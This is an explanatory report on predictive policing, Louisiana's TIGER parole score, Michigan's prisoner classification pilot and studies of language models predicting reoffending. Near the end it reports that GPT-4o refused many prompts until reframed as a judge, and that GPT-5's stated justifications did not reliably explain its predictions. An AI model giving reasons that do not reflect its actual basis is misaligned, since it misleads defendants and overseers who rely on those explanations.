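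The correction could fail in a real city for two reasons. First, a department needs to know where its officers went. When The Markup asked for such records, only one jurisdiction supplied enough to analyse. Another supplied two days' worth, and the rest said they had none or that the records were not public. Second, the correction adjusts only for the number of patrols. If officers in A search five people per shift and officers in B search one, police will find more drugs per patrol in A even if drug use is equal, and the corrected urn will settle on that false difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered crime does not track true crime.

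### Crimes that victims report

A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, whereas a drug sale generally enters the records only if an officer sees it. Ensign and colleagues call these reported and discovered incidents. Only discovered incidents drive the loop in their model, and their formula can be used to calculate how much reported ones weaken it. The table assumes that reports match true crime and that the forecast gives equal weight to both kinds:

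| True rates in A and B | B's fair share of patrols | Long-run share, discovered only | Long-run share, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

The mixture still over-polices B, but by 2 to 6 percentage points instead of 33 to 48. The severity of the feedback loop therefore depends mostly on which crimes a department puts into its software. Forecasts of drug dealing or illegal weapons are more exposed to the loop than forecasts of burglary or car theft.

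Victims' reports have their own bias. The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If people in A reported 60% of burglaries and people in B reported 40%, a forecast based on reports would send 60% of patrols to A even if both had the same number of burglaries. That error would stay the same size, because extra patrols would not change how often victims report burglaries.

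The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime. If a police car in area A prevents burglaries there, residents report fewer of them, and the next forecast moves some patrols to area B. PredPol's sales pitch depended on this kind of deterrence. For crimes that victims report, deterrence could outweigh the feedback loop.

### A simulation in Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

The urn model built on an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016). In *To predict and serve?*, they ran PredPol's published formula on Oakland's drug-crime records and compared the results with an independent estimate of drug use. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

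Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as places outside them. The researchers noted which parts of the city the formula would have flagged on each day of 2011. If police had followed those flags, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey indicated that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

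They then added feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the formula sent them, and the predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places widened. This assumption produces a milder feedback loop than the urn's. Two districts with equal crime would end up with records about 20% apart, enough to keep sending patrols to the same district but not to send all of them there.

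The company replied that it did not forecast drug crime at all. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, its spokesman said that such crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Other critics pointed out that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum answers in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the second objection, though a drug-crime report usually exists because an officer found drugs. The first objection still holds. The simulation shows what the formula would do with data on crimes that police discover, which the company agreed were unsuitable, but it is not evidence about burglary forecasts.

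PredPol's developers had evidence from real patrols. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, officers patrolled boxes chosen by either the formula or the department's crime analysts. The choice between the two was random, and the officers didn't know which had been used. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews research, patrolling the formula's boxes led to 7.4% less burglary and car crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol than patrolling the analysts' boxes. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* puts the reduction at 4.3 crimes a week at average patrol levels.

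Random assignment makes this much better evidence of an effect on crime than any simulation. The outcome was also a good choice, since victims report most burglaries and car thefts. But the people who ran the trials had a product to sell, and developers tend to evaluate their own risk tools more favourably than others do. The trials also lasted only five to eight months, too short to show much about a feedback loop that builds up over years.

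The developers later used the Los Angeles trial to examine race. According to The Markup's (2021) summary, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that people of colour made up about the same proportion of arrests whether the software or the analysts had chosen the boxes. This is good evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show that either was fair, because the analysts worked from the same police records. If both had sent 70% of patrols to neighbourhoods with half the burglaries, the trial would have found no difference between them.

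Lum and Isaac compared PredPol's formula with an estimate of true offending, which is the right standard for fairness, but they did not study real patrols. PredPol's developers did, but without an estimate of true offending. Neither team observed the feedback loop in a police department. The Markup looked for a link between predictions and arrests in 11 departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. The loop requires officers to follow the predictions, and in at least one city they mostly ignored them.

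### Plainfield: a forecast that nobody followed

Checking a crime forecast is usually difficult because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. Plainfield, New Jersey, provided an accidental solution. Its police department bought the software and supplied it with data but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions, about 80 a day, and officers happened to enter the box during the shift in only 129 cases. The Markup removed those cases and compared the rest with crime reports:

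| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | about 10,100 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes in a predicted box and shift | 20 | 8 |
| Predictions that came true | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The outlet's news story, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), led with the success rate of under 1%. That figure sounds worse than it is, because there were only 116 burglaries and about 10,100 predictions. Even software that foresaw every burglary would have succeeded about 1% of the time, unless several boxes covered the same crime. As with violence before trial, most positive predictions are wrong because the event is rare.

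A fairer test is to compare the share of crime that fell inside the boxes with the share of the city they covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles. On average, about ten boxes for robbery and assault were active at any time, covering about 2% of the city even at the generous 600-foot size The Markup used. They captured 14% of those crimes, roughly seven times as many as randomly placed boxes would have. The burglary boxes covered about 4% of the city and captured 7% of burglaries, but with only eight hits, the difference could be luck.

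The Markup describes PredPol as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and about right for burglary. But police departments don't choose where to patrol at random. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of all recorded crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so a map of last year's crimes might do as well as PredPol. The Markup did not make that comparison. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using PredPol, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

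### What the Chicago list did

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at the policy institute RAND, evaluated Chicago's first list in *Predictions put into practice*. They followed the 426 people on it in 2013, compared the city's homicide numbers with the earlier trend, and compared people on the list with others with similar records who were not on it.

The list did not reduce homicides. Government Technology's *Did Chicago's predictive policing program reduce homicide?* adds that people on it were no more or less likely to be involved in a shooting than similar people who were not. This comparison can show that being on the list did not make people safer, but not that the list picked the wrong people. If 5% of each group were shot, for example, both groups could still be at far greater risk than an average Chicagoan.

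People on the list were more likely to be arrested, according to mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a blog post about the study. They may have committed more crimes than the comparison group, or detectives may have gone to the list when they needed a suspect. If detectives did use the list this way, the arrests would seem to confirm its accuracy even though the list had helped cause them.

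The later versions could have shaped their own data further, because arrests were among their inputs. An officer who sees a high score might stop the person more often and find a weapon, and the weapons arrest would raise the next score. Some inputs, such as gunshot wounds, were much less dependent on police attention. The sixth version, introduced in January 2019, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation, which depend heavily on police attention.

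The city's inspector general found more ordinary failures. The department didn't recalculate the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. That would have stopped any feedback loop from raising them, but by the end they were more than two years out of date. The files included criminal activity by people after their recorded deaths. The models counted an arrest even if prosecutors had dropped the charge or a court had acquitted the person. Someone police had visited because of such a score could then face harsher charges at the next arrest.

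Some officers also misunderstood the scores. About 16% of the people scored were confirmed gang members on police files, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. Two commanders told the inspector general that they knew of no formal training. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in the narratives of arrest reports, which other agencies could read. A prosecutor or a language model given the file could then find an old prediction among the facts of a new case.

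RAND's study had little chance to change any of this. When it appeared, the department announced that it was already using the fifth version. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five. Even an accurate version might not have helped much. Ratcliffe said at a National Academies workshop that predictive policing needs well-implemented interventions as well as accurate predictions, and Chicago's commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names on the list.

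### How both systems ended

Chicago closed its programme on November 1, 2019, a month after the federal grant ran out. The inspector general's account suggests that it closed mainly because of practical problems. In January 2019 the department still had no plan to pay for the model with its own money, and by August it had not obtained the model from the university team that ran it. In an advisory published after the closure, the inspector general asked the department to delete the old scores and make sure other agencies could no longer see them.

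Geolitica planned to cease operations at the end of 2023. Some customers, including Elgin, had already left, and Plainfield had paid for predictions it did not use. SoundThinking, the company that makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model. The Plainfield results therefore don't apply directly to the replacement, which needs its own test.

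### Systems in use and planned in 2026

Britain, which is outside the EU and its AI Act, has the most ambitious public plan. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025) announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales, due to be fully working by 2030. Its designers will explore combining data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the second phase, which will map knife crime, theft, antisocial behaviour and violence against women and girls at street level. Pilot projects will aim to cut the targeted crime by 30% in their areas, starting with knife crime. A separate project will seek ways to identify and manage high-risk knife carriers, an approach closer to Chicago's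 than to PredPol's.

The map could create the feedback loop, depending on which knife crime data its designers use. Police mostly learn about stabbings from victims, witnesses and hospitals, but they mostly find knife possession by searching people. A map trained on possession would send officers to search more people in the places they already search most, while one trained on hospital admissions would be far less affected. Neither announcement specifies which data the map will use.

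Many British police forces already have smaller systems. In its report *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 forces had used predictive tools, 32 to forecast where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. London's Metropolitan Police profiles people partly from intelligence reports and can include someone who hasn't committed an offence. Essex Police's model uses data on a person's associates, mental health and drug use.

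Amnesty concludes that these tools are "supercharging racism", mainly on evidence from stop and search. In the West Midlands, where police use a knife-crime forecast, officers in 2024 stopped 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people. These figures do not show how much of the disparity the forecast caused, because officers could have been stopping Black people at a similar rate before they had it. But a forecast could be trained on records of such stops. Across the UK, 69% of searches led to no further action, so a system that counted searches as signs of crime would be wrong most of the time.

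The Home Office intends to fund police AI and regulate it at the same time. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, a campaign notice from September 2026, reports that the Home Office plans to invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme to spread AI tools across all 43 forces in England and Wales. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a tool, and police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A test before launch would catch a tool that starts out biased, but it could miss a feedback loop, which develops only after officers begin acting on the predictions. The watchdog would therefore also need to compare patrols and records over time.

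*Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes police using predictions for another purpose, to help send patrols to emergencies. Calls from the public don't depend on where police last patrolled, so that part of the work carries little risk of a feedback loop.

Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers. The units pass the information to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime. Officers will find contraband only in the cars they search, so if the units use those finds to refine their choice of drivers, they will learn nothing about the drivers police never stop. Having police stop some drivers at random would provide that information, but it would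 mean stopping people with no prediction against them.

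## Louisiana's TIGER score: a treatment tool that became a bar to parole

Chicago's police used one score both to offer people help and to pick them out for tougher prosecution. Louisiana's corrections department helped develop a score called TIGER to find the prisoners who most needed counselling or job training. Since August 2024, state law has similarly turned that score to a harsher use, denying parole hearings to prisoners with a moderate or high score. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia were free to override a score, but Louisiana's parole board is not. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

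### Three uses of the same score

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. It came out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The corrections department developed it with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU), using a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, an attorney who helped create it, told ProPublica that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would give the people with the highest scores addiction counselling, therapy and job training before they went home.

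In 2018 the state also began using the score in parole decisions. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presents this as a way to release more people. An older tool with 13 questions had put most prisoners in the middle category, and Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that under it "almost no one got out". TIGER rated most prisoners low risk. LSU law students cited low scores when arguing for a client's release, and parole officers used the scores to decide whom to supervise closely. LSU partly credits TIGER for a fall in the prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to under 27,000 in 2021. Laws passed in 2017 had also made more people eligible for parole, so the score's contribution is unclear.

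At this stage the board could still parole someone with a poor score. Some members refused to, but Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board for four years, gave the score less weight than a prisoner's disciplinary record, completed programmes, and the views of the warden and the victims.

In March 2024, Governor Jeff Landry signed the law that ended this discretion, and it took effect that August. People already in prison now need a low TIGER score, among other conditions, to qualify for a parole hearing. No other measure of risk counts towards eligibility. A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1, 2024.

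### Why good conduct cannot lower the score

TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. Most of these are facts about the past, and none of the inputs reflects what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself. A prisoner who finishes every class offered will have the same score as one who refuses them all if their histories match. Catalonia's RisCanvi, by contrast, also includes facts that can change during a sentence.

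This design is sensible for choosing whom to treat, because staff need the score before treatment begins. It causes problems when the state uses the same score years later to decide whether a person has changed enough to leave prison.

Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences when he became eligible for a parole hearing in September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. In prison he had trained for a trade, attended anger management classes and joined a drug treatment programme, and he had no recent disciplinary offences. His daughter had made up a room for him in her New Orleans home. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible, because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had broken the terms of his parole decades before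 by drinking and staying out after curfew.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. A court had sentenced him in 2012 to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice before. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addiction and kept taking classes after he had earned the maximum time off his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, Allen was sober, had a full-time job as a truck driver, and had kept to the terms of his parole.

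Allen's case shows the kind of evidence a board could hear before the law changed. Alexander had similar evidence but could not present it to a board. Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40% of people with a moderate score return to prison, he may be one of the 60% who do not.

### How much of the fall in paroles the score explains

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some of them would not be eligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 parole hearings because of prisoners' scores. The board paroled six people in the first months under the new law, after averaging 32 a month in 2023.

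A later analysis by ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News compares Landry's first two years in office with the two years before:

| | Two years before | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroles as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

Paroles fell by 78% because the board held fewer hearings and granted parole in a smaller share of them. If it had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, 515 fewer than before. The lower grant rate reduced paroles by another 158.

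The TIGER rule can explain only some of the drop in hearings, and it can't explain the lower grant rate. Since August 2024 everyone who reaches the board has had a low score, which ought to make members more willing to grant parole. Other changes explain the lower rate better. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees vote for parole in only about 21% of cases. The law also now requires a unanimous vote in every case, whereas a majority used to be enough for some crimes. If three members each voted yes in half of all cases, independently of one another, a majority rule would free 50% of applicants and a unanimity rule 12.5%. Real members agree more often than that, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still be large. Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, had a hearing in July 2025 and lost by one vote.

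The drop in hearings has several causes too. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points out that the 2017 laws created a temporary surge of eligible people, most of whom have since gone home. The abolition of parole for new crimes can't have mattered much yet, since few people convicted of those crimes would have been due for a hearing.

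The 70 cancellations, about 16 a month, suggest that the score accounts for roughly a third of the fall in hearings, which averaged 45 a month. The share could easily be larger, because the cancellations leave out prisoners who never applied once they knew their rating. It could also be smaller, if some of the 70 would have failed the new disciplinary test as well. A better estimate would need a count of the people whom the score alone kept out.

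The same caution applies to forecasts of the policy's cost. James Austin, a corrections expert, estimates that recent changes will nearly double the prison population in six years, from about 28,000 to 55,800. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a similar forecast for 2034, with about $2 billion for new prisons. Both forecasts cover the whole rollback of parole. In Landry's first two years, the prison population rose by about 1,700.

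### The legislators' reasons and the objections

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that the board was receiving so many hopeless petitions that it could not give priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica counters that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because the number of cases heard doesn't measure how many applications were waiting.

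Landry's reasons were broader. He called early release a slap in the face to victims and blamed violent crime on lenient sentences and failed rehabilitation programmes. "The revolving door is insulting," he told legislators. Nordyke had also spoken of a revolving door, saying that TIGER's whole purpose was to slow it down.

According to state figures, 22.2% of the people the old board paroled returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full terms. These figures don't suggest that the board was reckless, but they also don't show that parole itself prevents crime. The board chose people it thought were safe, who would probably have done better than the rest even without parole.

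Former board members object that the score replaces the board's judgment. "Why have a parole board?" asked Keith Jones, who served from 2018 to 2020. He and two colleagues did not object to using TIGER as one factor among many. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's and Virginia's reforms, objects to the factors used to calculate the score. She argues that counting work history makes poorer people less eligible for parole, and that counting drug convictions penalises Black people because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners. Nobody has published TIGER's error rates by race, so the size of any disparity is unknown.

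Louisiana's use of the score may also violate the US Constitution, which forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so making it depend on a score that the prisoner can't lower appears to increase the punishment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, has taken a similar argument seriously. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes the case of Richard Kyles, who received a life sentence in 1975, when a simple majority of a parole panel could release him after 20 years. Texas later required two thirds of the full board for certain prisoners. The judges held that applying this rule to crimes committed before the change may be unconstitutional.

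The Texas case is closer to Louisiana's unanimity rule than to the TIGER rule, which takes away the hearing. Alexander lost a real chance of release, since about half of hearings used to end that way, though the state could reply that parole was never guaranteed. There is no widely reported ruling on the TIGER rule itself, and in May 2026 Webster and his colleagues' article still described the board's power as largely held by an algorithm.

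Louisiana still rewards progress in prison. According to *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off* (Bell, 2026), a law passed in 2026 takes time off a prisoner's sentence for earning an associate's degree. But the degree doesn't improve the prisoner's TIGER score, and the law is of little use to Alexander, who left school in the fourth grade and can't read or write.

### Validated for what?

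LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the older tool, based on 15 years of records for more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. That is a large body of real outcomes. But an accuracy figure depends on where the threshold is, and the university doesn't give one. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 prisoners as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | Prisoners | Return to prison | Do not return | Share returning |
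|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| Moderate | 350 | 140 | 210 | 40% |
| High | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |

TIGER has an AUC of 0.70, which is typical. If only a high rating counts as a prediction of return, it is 72% accurate. If moderate ratings count too, as they do in Louisiana's law, it is 65% accurate, which is worse than predicting that nobody will return, which would be 69% accurate.

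The lower threshold is still a good choice for assigning treatment. It reaches 230 of the 310 people who would return, though 270 others get counselling they don't need. If the state uses the same threshold to bar parole, those 270 people lose their chance of early release. Each extra year in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision. Barring only people with high ratings would reduce the number wrongly barred from 270 to 60. The AUC is the same for both thresholds and both uses, so legislators can't use a study that reports only the AUC to choose a threshold or to decide whether to have a bar at all.

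Successful treatment also makes the score out of date. Suppose that 40 of 100 prisoners with a moderate rating would return to prison without help, and that therapy and job training reduce this to 25. Their histories haven't changed, so all 100 keep the rating that went with a 40% risk. The more TIGER improves treatment, as it was meant to, the more its score overstates a prisoner's risk by the time he is due for parole.

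In Angelova's study, most of the judges' overrides made results worse, and supporters of the bar could argue that parole boards may make the same mistakes. But the study held the number of people released constant, which Louisiana's law does not. The tool also leaves out a prisoner's conduct over ten years, which is the kind of information that the better judges used well.

Louisiana has the records to test its rule directly, because from 2018 to 2024 the board released some people with moderate ratings, including Allen. If they returned to prison about as rarely as people with low ratings, the board could pick out safe people whom the law now bars from parole. If they returned much more often, legislators would have some evidence for the rule.

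### Michigan's pilot

Michigan is at an earlier stage with a different kind of score. On December 1, 2026, its corrections department began testing a new way to assign men to security levels at selected prisons. The four main levels determine how freely a prisoner can move, how closely staff watch him and which activities he can join. *Prisons Using AI to Predict When Incarcerated People Will Commit Future Crimes* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that a committee of staff at each prison used to do the screening. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that began as a project at Google, helped design the replacement.

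The department expects the new system to improve its predictions of violence by about 30%, according to *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, a copy of the announcement published by the local radio station WHMI. Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated this figure. If the old method had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase in AUC would raise it to 0.78, better than any of the sentencing tools in the 2022 review. A 30% increase in its margin over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50, would raise it only to 0.63.

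Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) reports the 30% as a target for reducing the risk of violence, but better prediction is not the same as less violence. Michigan recorded 355 assaults on staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, both higher than the year before (CBS News, 2026). The state holds about 32,000 people, so even if a different prisoner had committed each assault, fewer than 3% of prisoners would have committed one that year. Suppose the old method put 20% of prisoners in the high-risk group, and that group included half of the attackers. About 7% of the group would then have attacked someone. If a new method identified 30% more attackers with a group of the same size, the figure would rise to about 9%, so more than nine in ten of the people under tighter restrictions would still not have attacked anyone.

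Wilkins and others described the system as AI, but Recidiviz states in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) that it does not use AI to classify prisoners and that the algorithm is rules-based. That is plausible, since most risk tools are simple formulas. But rules can still be as rigid as Louisiana's, and Michigan's announcement does not state what the inputs are, whether staff can override the result or how the department will check for bias.

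AI could also affect a rules-based score through the records used to calculate it. Recidiviz, a nonprofit, uses AI to summarise case notes for prison and probation agencies but leaves decisions to people. In *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, a post on its website, Inagaki (2026) warns that a note that misreports what someone said can affect that person's housing or liberty, and counts a wrong custody level caused by such an error as a failure. There is no evidence that AI-written notes feed into Michigan's classifications, but a rules-based classification could still use them.

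Michigan's plan avoids some of Louisiana's problems. The department is testing the tool on the decision it is meant for before adopting it more widely. It also plans to keep reviewing prisoners' levels with current data, so a man's behaviour should be able to change his level. Under the Michigan Administrative Code, a prisoner who objects to a reclassification can file a grievance.

Security labels can still influence parole. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told the Daily Press about a young man who was refused parole because prison records listed him as a gang member. A review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years, and once the prison removed the label, he was able to join a programme and go home. Prisoners at higher security levels also have less access to vocational training and college courses, which parole boards may look for. A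 score that Michigan has tested only for predicting violence inside prison could therefore help keep someone there, even if no law makes it a condition of release.

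## Language models asked to predict reoffending

Most risk tools, including Louisiana's, turn a short list of facts into a number. A language model can work from a paragraph of description, a hearing transcript or a whole case file, and it needs no records of past offenders from the place that uses it. Researchers first tested language models' predictions on the defendants in ProPublica's Broward County files. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) put 50 defendants and their outcomes in the prompt as examples, then asked models of different sizes about other defendants. Larger models were no fairer, and the largest were slightly less fair than COMPAS on the researchers' measure.

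### The Broward County defendants again

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, compared language models with both COMPAS and people. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, all now well out of date, the same short descriptions of 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid had shown to online workers. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

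The models' accuracy was on average within 2 percentage points of COMPAS's 65%. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than lay people, but they compared the models with the majority vote of about 20 people, which was right 67% of the time. Individual participants averaged 62%, as Lin and colleagues also report. A model with no training on local outcomes therefore did about as well as one person and slightly worse than the majority vote.

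The models' predictions matched the crowd's for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched those of COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. A court that replaced COMPAS with one of the models would have changed the prediction for at least a third of defendants, with nearly the same accuracy.

All three models also predicted too much reoffending. In the data, 47.6% of the defendants were rearrested, and COMPAS and the crowd predicted reoffending at about that rate. The models' excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, then white defendants, then Black defendants, though they still predicted reoffending most often for Black defendants, whose recorded rearrest rate was higher.

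Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem. Suppose a predictor is right about 640 of the 1,000 defendants. If it flags 476 people, the number of recidivists in the sample, it wrongly flags 180 and misses 180. If it flags 600 with the same accuracy, it wrongly flags 242 and misses 118. The real excess was probably larger than Mallari and colleagues measured, because of the data error Barenstein found. If the sample contains the same share of wrongly included recidivists as the full file, its true rearrest rate is about 39%.

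A likely cause of the models' overprediction is that the prompts did not state how often people in Broward County are arrested again. Lin's participants similarly predicted too much violence when they got no feedback on their answers. Adding the COMPAS score to the prompt lowered the models' rate of yes answers to below the true rearrest rate and raised their accuracy for every group. Much of the overprediction therefore seems to come from where the models set the threshold for a yes. The same may be true of Llama 3, which was harsher than the commissioner in Dane County.

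### Race, photographs and instructions not to discriminate

Mallari and colleagues ran every test with and without the defendant's race. Ganguli's team had found that including race made no significant difference to accuracy, but in these tests it did, and the effect varied by model and by the defendant's race. GPT-4o became more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black ones. Llama improved for Black and Hispanic defendants, and Mistral got worse for Hispanic ones. The best models came close to COMPAS only when the description included race, and a court would probably have to reject that use of race.

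The researchers then added photographs to the descriptions for GPT-4o and Llama. The photographs showed volunteers from a research database, matched to the defendants by demographics, so they gave no information about what a defendant would do. In general, the models predicted reoffending less often and became more accurate, although Llama became less accurate for Black defendants. A blank placeholder image had nearly the same effect, as did a randomly chosen face. The models apparently reacted to the presence of an image and hardly at all to its contents.

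GPT-4o refused to answer most of the prompts with photographs until the researchers added an instruction saying it was a judge deciding how likely a person was to reoffend. They used this instruction only in the tests with images, so it may also account for some of the change. In either case, something unrelated to the defendant altered the prediction.

Telling the models to ignore protected characteristics and treat discrimination as illegal also had uneven results. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Llama answered yes far less often and became less accurate for almost every group, while Mistral became less accurate for Black defendants. The instruction also led to more refusals, which were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. In one refusal, GPT-4o listed age, one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, among the things it could not consider.

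*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce bias without changing the prompt. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to have it reason through the same case many times and take a vote, but this can amplify bias if many of the attempts rely on the same stereotype. The researchers trained a small second model to score each reasoning step for fairness, and gave higher-scoring attempts more weight in the vote. On the Broward County data, this cut the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy.

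Chouldechova's identity implies that, while base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates must also change the false negative rates or predictive values. A court would need those figures too before calling the result fairer. The fairness scores also depend on how accurately another language model labelled the examples behind them. That model agreed with human labels on 75% of a sample, compared with 88% agreement between humans.

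### GPT-5 and the parole transcripts

A language model given seven or eight facts about a person has little information that a formula can't also use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a test of this with GPT-4o-mini and tabular data from a randomized trial on sentencing. The model's judgments of who was most likely to reoffend added nothing statistically detectable to a conventional prediction.

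Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave language models much more information. They asked seven models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. They compared these models with a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 past cases, with 91 administrative facts about each. GPT-5 made better predictions than the conventional model, although nobody had trained it to predict arrests.

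The language models were compared with a strong predictive model, which closely resembles an earlier one by the same researchers, Laqueur and Copus. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes the earlier model, which used 91 variables, including age, sentence, time in prison and previous arrests. Laqueur and Copus trained it on data from 4,168 people released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. Using its predictions, they estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the share of released people who were arrested, either for any crime or for a violent felony.

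The 2026 paper is still forthcoming, and its abstract does not give the size of GPT-5's lead, which matters a great deal with only 113 cases. If 34 of the 113 people were arrested again and a model ranked them with an AUC of 0.70, the margin of error would be about 0.11, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.81. Comparing two models on the same people is somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.05 could still easily be luck. GPT-5 was also the best of seven language models tested, and the top score in a group that size is usually partly due to luck.

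The choice of transcripts also matters because of the selective labels problem. A sample of only paroled people leaves out most of those whose answers worried the board, so the model's accuracy on them remains unknown. The researchers in the earlier study partly addressed this by checking their predictions against people whom the board had refused to parole and who left prison at the end of their maximum sentence.

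GPT-5's result is still the best evidence that a general-purpose model can match or beat an actuarial tool at predicting reoffending. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, and there is no widely reported test of how well late-2026 models predict rearrest.

### Reasons that do not explain the prediction

A language model can write a justification for each prediction, which no points scale does, but Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. A defendant like Eric Loomis, who wanted to know why COMPAS had rated him high risk, could not rely on them for an answer.

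Suppose a model rates a prisoner high risk and gives unfinished drug treatment as the reason, but he has a certificate showing he finished it. If the rating was actually based on his age and record, correcting the error will not change it, and he will have used his one hearing to dispute a fact that didn't affect the rating. The Public Safety Assessment uses a points system, so he could have worked out for himself how a correction would change his score.

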